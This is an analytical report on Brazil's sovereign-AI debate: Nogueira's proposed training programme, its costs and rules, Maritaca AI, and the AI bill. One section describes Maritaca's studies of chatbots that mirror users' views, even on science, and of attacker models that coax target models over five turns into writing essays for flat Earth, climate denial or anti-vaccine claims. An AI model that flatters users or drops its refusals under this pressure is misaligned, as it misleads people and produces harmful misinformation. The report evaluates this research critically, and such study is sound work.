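A team could keep its code private if it agreed to an audit. The organising committee would check, in confidence, that the team had working code for every stage of training and had prepared its own data. An outside auditor would have to reproduce the team's results. The top two finalists would then get priority for contracts to supply models to Serpro, the federal data-processing company, and other federal bodies.

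In June 2026, Serpro chose MeetKai Brasil to develop "sovereign AI" solutions on Serpro's infrastructure (Rosso, 2026, *MeetKai Brasil é escolhida pelo Serpro para desenvolver soluções de IA soberana*). Some of the demand that Nogueira wants to reserve for his programme's two winners may therefore have gone to other suppliers by the time the winners emerge.

### What the money would buy

Nogueira bases the R$4 million on 32 B200 chips at US$5 an hour for six months, with five reais to the dollar. Six months is about 4,380 hours:

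32 × 4,380 × US$5 × 5 ≈ R$3.5 million

That leaves R$0.5 million of the grant, which would cover little of six months' salaries for a team of specialists. Teams with no other income would have to rent fewer chips, which they could do because Nogueira lets them spend the money as they like.

The computing is enough for a team to learn on. With the same chip efficiency and rule of thumb that he uses for Maritaca's own training, 32 chips could train a model with 4 billion weights on about 19 trillion tokens in six months if they did nothing else. His budget for a generation of models puts only about a fifth of the money into the largest runs, and a team that kept to that proportion could still use about 4 trillion tokens. This fits his expectation that Phase 1 would produce models with a few billion weights. He encourages teams to start from OLMo 3, a model for which the Allen Institute for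 AI published the training data, code and logs as well as the weights.

The programme's R$266 million is not enough to train a leading model. It is about US$53 million, roughly half of the US$100 million that Nogueira gives as the minimum for one frontier pre-training run, and the programme divides it among 20 teams. A finalist would receive R$46 million over the 18 months, or about US$9 million, less than a tenth of his minimum.

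Nogueira answers that the programme isn't meant to rival GPT-5.5. He wants it "to light the spark" by training people who can do pre-training and building the code and infrastructure they need. Judged by that goal, the budget makes sense, and the R$128 million that would go to teams eliminated along the way is partly spending on education.

The answer also weakens the first half of his essay. A threat to cut off foreign AI would be just as serious after 18 months, when Brazil would have several dozen experienced engineers and a few models that would probably be worse than an adapted open-weights one. Somebody would still have to pay for a much larger training run to produce a strong alternative. Nogueira says the companies should pay for it from their own revenue, because the government cannot fund AI development forever. But most Brazilian companies of this kind still have limited access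 to investment, so it is hard to see where the survivors would find US$100 million.

### An applicant's own rules

Nogueira says openly that Maritaca would apply, and several of his rules would suit it. Counting papers and citations per member favours a small team with a much-cited leader like him. Counting downloads favours people who published popular models years ago, as he did with BERTimbau. The rule on private code matters even more, because he writes that Maritaca has invested millions in its training system and would not take part if it had to publish that system.

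Most of these rules also have a sensible purpose. An 18-month programme can't spend its first year teaching people what a neural network is, and past work is the best available evidence that they already know. Good university groups would do well on the same measures.

The AI judges don't solve the problem. Nogueira argues that LLMs applying published criteria leave less room for bias than a closed committee does. They may reduce favouritism in how the criteria are applied, but the choice of criteria matters at least as much, and a prospective applicant drafted them. The leading LLMs are also foreign, so using them as judges seems inconsistent with the programme's aim of independence.

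The human committee has a similar problem. Members would need more than 2,000 citations for deep-learning papers in the past five years and a record of contributing to open models, code or data. Few people in Brazil are likely to meet that standard, and many of them would want to compete. Nogueira proposes no rule to keep applicants or their recent co-authors off the committee. A government that liked the plan could fix this fairly easily by having people with no stake in the outcome rewrite the criteria and choose the members.

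### Other ways to build a national model

Some people want the government to assemble one consortium of large companies and institutions. Nogueira expects it to be slow because it would have no rival and no clear leader. He also expects it to admit the best-connected institutions and leave out small groups and newcomers.

The best argument for a consortium is scale. The R$1.1 billion in the draft PBIA is about US$220 million at Nogueira's exchange rate, which is above his minimum for a frontier run. One team could attempt a run with that money, but it would be too little if split among 20 teams. The planned supercomputer could also help. At US$5 an hour, US$100 million buys 20 million chip-hours, which a machine equal to 3,200 B200s could supply in about nine months if used for nothing else.

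Switzerland and Portugal also provide precedents for a national model. *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (2026), a discussion paper on Brazil's digital sovereignty, includes Switzerland's "open, transparent and sovereign" LLM among its foreign cases. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained that model, Apertus, from scratch and published how they did it. Amado (2026) reports in *Governo lança Amália, modelo linguagem aberto de IA para "soberania digital"* that Portugal backed a single national model, Amália, with €5.5 million and a further €1.5 million for work up to 2027. The €7 million total is a little less than one finalist would receive in Nogueira's programme.

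Collaboration and competition can also be combined, as in South Korea, where consortia compete with each other. Brazil could fund two or three groups of universities and companies and give each enough computing power to train a much larger model. This would keep some of the competitive pressure that Nogueira values. But it would shut out more of the newcomers he wants to include, and a failed training run would cost more.

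Regional projects have other advantages. The northeastern state of Piauí has SoberanIA, a project to develop Portuguese-language AI for public services. A state government has its own records and users, so it can build for a need it already understands. Latam-GPT, coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, spreads the cost and work of collecting text across Latin America. But it builds on Meta's Llama, so Brazilians would not learn from it how to train a model from scratch, and it has to cover Spanish as well as Portuguese.

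The Federal University of Goiás has already released a small model called Lumi. It came out on 28 October 2026, has 4 billion weights and runs on fairly modest hardware, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Lumi* (2026). Del Carmen's *Universidade brasileira lança IA para reduzir dependência estrangeira* (2026) reports that companies can adapt it with their own data, and they can do this without sending sensitive information to a supplier. Lumi is about the size that Nogueira expects from a Phase 1 team. If the university trained it from random weights, at least one public laboratory already has much of the skill that Phase 1 is meant to teach.

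The cheapest option is to build a specialised model instead of a general one. LNCC (2026), the national scientific computing laboratory, includes small and field-specific models alongside large ones in its purchase terms for new PBIA computing capacity. Brazil has legal, medical and tax records that foreign developers can't easily get. Sabiá-4's lead on federal laws suggests that training on local text helps, though the medical exam results suggest the opposite. Specialising also leaves Brazil dependent on someone else's base model, unless the specialised model is small enough to train from scratch.

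### Whether a foreign base can be sovereign

Whether a country needs a model trained from scratch depends on what it wants to control. Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) describes sovereignty as developing the country's own capabilities along the whole AI production chain, controlling data and critical technologies, and guarding against supply restrictions by other countries. Yet for projects that should show results within about a year, the ministry accepts commercial models adapted to Brazilian use. It treats independence as a long-term goal and does not require it of every system the state uses.

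By that standard, an adapted model such as Sabiá is partly sovereign. If it runs in Brazil on weights that Maritaca holds, a foreign developer can't switch it off, and a customer's data can stay in the country. But if the original developer published only the weights, Maritaca can't inspect the text used in the original training or repeat that training with different choices. Maritaca also has to wait for someone else to publish a better base model.

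South Korea applies a stricter standard. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the national programme, partly because Naver's model reused weights from Alibaba's Qwen. An adapted model would probably not meet that standard.

Training from scratch would give Brazil control over the data and the method, but not over the chips. Nogueira bases his programme's cost estimate on Nvidia hardware. President Lula's government planned to spend R$2 billion on one American and one Chinese supercomputer, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). Officials told CDO Magazine that they expected Nvidia to win the contract for the machine in Rio Grande do Norte. Buying from both countries makes it harder for either one to stop Brazilian training altogether. But software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to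 run on Huawei's, so a team that wanted this protection would have to learn to use both.

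## Bias, persuasion, risk and regulation

In 2026 Maritaca published two studies of how language models behave when a user keeps pressing them. One measures whether models take sides on contested questions or agree with the user, and Sabiá-4 did badly on it. The other measures how often one model can get another to write an essay against scientific consensus, and it included no Sabiá models.

### How LLM Bias Bench works

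A chatbot asked whether abortion should be legal will often reply that it has no personal opinions, but it may still concede point after point to a user who argues for one side (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* presents LLM Bias Bench, which tests chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese for both fixed opinions and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

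The test has 38 claims, including 15 on politics and values, 11 on Brazil's economy and six on settled science. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.6 plays three users: one who agrees with it, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. Each user has two five-turn conversations with the model being tested, for a total of 228 conversations per model. In the first, the user asks for the model's opinion and presses harder each time it avoids the question. In the second, the user never asks for an opinion; the two committed users argue their side with growing force, while the undecided one explores both sides.

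A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then classifies the last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, neutral or refusing, and must cite evidence from the text. The tested model has a steady position if it agrees with the claim whoever is asking, and is mirroring the user if it endorses the claim when talking to the supporter but rejects it when talking to the opponent. The benchmark also counts two matching verdicts plus a neutral or refusing one as a weaker position.

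The team tested 13 models. For some of them, the table shows the share of the 38 claims on which each model mirrored the user or held a position.

| Model | Mirrors user when asked (%) | Mirrors user in debate (%) | Holds position when asked (%) | Holds position in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 61 | 92 | 39 | 8 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 50 | 79 | 47 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 8 | 50 | 61 |
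| Kimi K2 | 32 | 24 | 55 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 37 | 55 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 76 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 87 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66 | 92 | 32 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 95 | 21 | 3 |
| Median of all 13 | 50 | 79 | 39 | 18 |

In debate, Sabiá-4 mirrored the user on 35 of the 38 claims, the same number as Qwen. Only Llama 4 Maverick did so more often. The smaller Sabiazinho-4 mirrored the user less often, matching the median.

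Nogueira and colleagues say that debate produces two to three times as much sycophancy as direct questions, but their results show a smaller effect for most models. The median rose from 50% to 79%, a factor of about 1.6, and only Llama and Gemini more than doubled.

When asked directly, Sabiá-4 held a position on 15 claims, including all six on science. Its answers rated Lula above Bolsonaro, opposed an amnesty for Bolsonaro and described the Bolsa Família cash transfers as effective, but opposed a wealth tax. It kept few of these positions in a debate. Even on evolution and homeopathy, it switched to agreeing with whichever side the user took. This is more worrying than its answers about presidents because the science questions have correct answers.

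Haiku and Kimi K2 show that models don't have to behave this way. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test this. Haiku's low score is only partly a virtue, because on some topics it argued against whichever side the user took.

### Limits of the benchmark

The results for single topics are noisy. When the team reran 148 conversations with the same settings, the verdict changed in 31. Four judge models all agreed on 70% of a sample of 300 conversations. Totals over 38 topics are steadier and clearly show that Sabiá-4 is far more sycophantic than Haiku, but its exact rank among the worst models is unreliable.

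It is also hard to say what counts as a "position" in these tests. The direct test ends with the user demanding an answer as forcefully as possible, so some models may pick a side just to comply. In the debate test, the judge assesses whether the model conceded the user's arguments, which isn't quite the same as holding an opinion.

The benchmark also does not measure whether a model's politics differ from those of Brazilians. *Modelos de linguagem e viés político* (Freitas, Borges and Borges, 2026) compares models with Brazilian public opinion. Nogueira and colleagues warn that hidden bias could affect summaries and drafts, but they tested only conversations about the claims themselves.

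Mirroring also appears outside Maritaca's test. FAPESP's news service, Agência FAPESP, describes a separate study that calls LLMs "ideological chameleons". The study's researchers suggest explicitly asking a model for the arguments on both sides. They add that anchoring answers in facts, a common remedy for errors, is difficult on topics where people disagree.

### Models persuading other models

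Bias Bench also tested whether a stronger model argues more persuasively. Sabiazinho-4 was one of three models that played the user. It was nearly as persuasive as the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 on topics where the other model started out neutral, winning it over in 77% of conversations, compared with 84% for Opus. Sabiazinho-4 was somewhat worse at changing the other model's view when it already leaned one way, succeeding in 59% of conversations, compared with 71% for Opus.

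The second study, Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence*, uses a harder test. An attacker model has five turns to get a subject model to write a persuasive essay for a false or discredited claim. The six topics are creationism, a flat Earth, climate denial, opposition to vaccines, racial hierarchies of intelligence and Holocaust denial. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each played both roles, in all nine possible pairings. Each pairing had ten conversations per topic, for a total of 540. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the subject wrote the essay at any point, even with a disclaimer.

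The attackers succeeded in about 29% of conversations, but the rate varied widely by topic and model. When Opus attacked another copy of Opus, it got the essay every time on creationism, a flat Earth and climate denial, and half the time on vaccines. Attempts on Holocaust denial almost never succeeded. As the target, Opus wrote the essay 51% of the time, Qwen 24% and Grok 11%. Most successes came by the third or fourth turn.

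Qwen refused to generate requests for Holocaust denial and usually refused to generate them for the essay on race and intelligence, so some of the zeros don't measure resistance.

Maritaca also tried five attackers of different strengths, four of them from the Qwen family. The success rate against Qwen3.5-397B rose from 10% for the weakest attacker to 40% for Opus. The company concludes that stronger models persuade better, but general ability can't be the whole explanation, since Grok succeeded as an attacker in only 12% of the main experiment's conversations.

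The study measures whether a model stops refusing a request, so "persuasion" overstates the result. When a model writes a flat-Earth essay, there is no sign that its view of the Earth has changed. Some of the refusals were also weak from the start. Maritaca says Opus rejects these requests when they arrive in a single message, yet Opus wrote the essay in its first reply in 17% of the conversations in which it was the target. The attacker may have worded its opening request better than an ordinary user would.

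Maritaca AI infers two risks from the results. The first is that, when several AI agents work together, a compromised or misaligned agent could get another to produce material that the second agent would refuse to give a human user. The experiment supports this fairly directly, at least for essays.

The second is that companies or campaigns could turn the same persuasive ability on people. Maritaca argues that humans would be easier to persuade than models because humans haven't been trained to refuse, but the study offers no evidence for this. Maritaca's blog describes the work as a study of models' capacity to "persuade users", although every user in it was a model. People also have their own beliefs, can check a claim elsewhere and can stop reading.

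Research on people gives better evidence. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Making the model larger had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. How an operator trains and instructs a model may therefore matter more in an election than whether it is the strongest available.

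### What Maritaca discloses about safety

Neither the persuasion study nor the Sabiá-4 technical report has results on how well Sabiá resists such requests. Laitz and colleagues describe preference alignment as a way to improve style and attention to detail, and do not mention using it to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

They also report no tests of refusals, misuse or dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their conversation benchmark includes categories for sycophancy and for standing up to a user's challenges, but they publish only the overall score. In the bank payments test, a model succeeds by doing what the user asks, and the report describes no test of whether Sabiá-4 would refuse a fraudulent payment.

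Maritaca may have run such tests without publishing them. The base model may also have come with safety training, but Maritaca's further training can change how it responds to harmful requests. Testing becomes more important as Maritaca gives its models more tools.

Maritaca AI lists "responsible AI" on its research page as one of its three areas of investment. Of the 16 publications listed there, only the Bias Bench paper is mainly about a risk from model behaviour. The page has no safety framework, a document that sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. It also has no model card, a standard summary of a model's uses, limits and test results. Maritaca may still have rules against misuse in its terms of service or customer contracts.

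The Brazilian nonprofit Alana (2026) examined chatbots, including Maritaca's, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok, as tools for teaching African, Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture. It found that none had notable safeguards concerning its own errors.

### Nogueira on jobs and power

In his essay on national AI, Nogueira worries most about jobs. He repeats a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an imminent "bloodbath" in the labour market, and expects to be among the first affected. He thinks lawyers, accountants, financial analysts, journalists and programmers are exposed because they spend most of the day at a computer.

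Nogueira's main evidence is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experienced professionals compare AI output with human work without knowing which is which. It covers 44 occupations, and GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. The score supports his claim that AI can match professionals on many individual tasks, but it doesn't show how many jobs will disappear, because a job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result. He accuses Brazil's economic, political and intellectual leaders of inaction, but his plan would fund AI laboratories and has no measures for workers who lose their jobs.

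He also fears the power that AI gives to the few companies able to train the best models. Part of this fear is that a foreign supplier could cut Brazil off, but he also lists many uses that he doesn't want to leave to foreign AI. They include drafting court documents, which a 2025 resolution of the National Justice Council allows, as well as auditing public spending, granting credit, triaging hospital patients and moderating social media.

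Nogueira objects to foreign control of these systems but says little about whether AI should do such work at all. A Brazilian model could also make a bad credit decision or put a false statement in a judgment. His team's benchmark, Bias Bench, gives courts another reason for care, since a model that sides with whoever is arguing could be a poor assistant to a judge. The benchmark didn't test legal disputes, so a court would have to check this separately.

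None of these concerns is about AI systems escaping human control. Nogueira cites two findings about AI and cybersecurity, but he uses them to show how fast AI is improving. The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos helped it fix 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month. The closest Maritaca comes to the subject is the persuasion study's remark about misaligned agents, which concerns what one agent could extract from another.

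### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil still has no general AI law. The main proposal, bill PL 2338/2023, has passed the Senate, and on 1 October 2026 it was under discussion in the Chamber of Deputies with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The Chamber had come close to a vote in June, but its president, Hugo Motta, then said the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections, and companies meanwhile had to deal with the electoral court's strict AI rules, according to Startupi's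 *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The framework was still under debate on 9 November, when Startupi published *Regulação de IA não assusta empresas* (2026).

Two parts of the Senate's version, passed in December 2024, matter most to a small developer. The first, on copyright, would require developers to disclose the protected works they used in training, let rights holders refuse such use, and pay for commercial use, with the amount depending partly on the developer's size. Maritaca gathers much of its training text from the web, so it could owe money to publishers and authors. Disclosure could be even harder, because Maritaca may not know which works its base model was trained on.

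The other part covers general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" would have to test for foreseeable harms and document them before a commercial release. It isn't clear whether this would apply to Sabiá. If it did, Maritaca would need the kind of safety testing that is missing from the Sabiá-4 report. The Chamber can still change both parts.

Narrower bills are advancing separately. In June, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI users that would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Bias Bench wouldn't be enough for such an audit, because it measures opinions, not whether a system treats groups of people unequally. The same committee approved a bill that would explicitly extend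 data-protection rules to the data AI systems use, Gazeta Digital reports in *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Congress is also considering a law on AI in the public sector, where Nogueira hopes to find customers.

Nogueira does not mention PL 2338 in his essay, and a search of Brazilian news found no statement on the bill from him or Maritaca. Either may have commented in an interview, at a congressional hearing or through a trade association.
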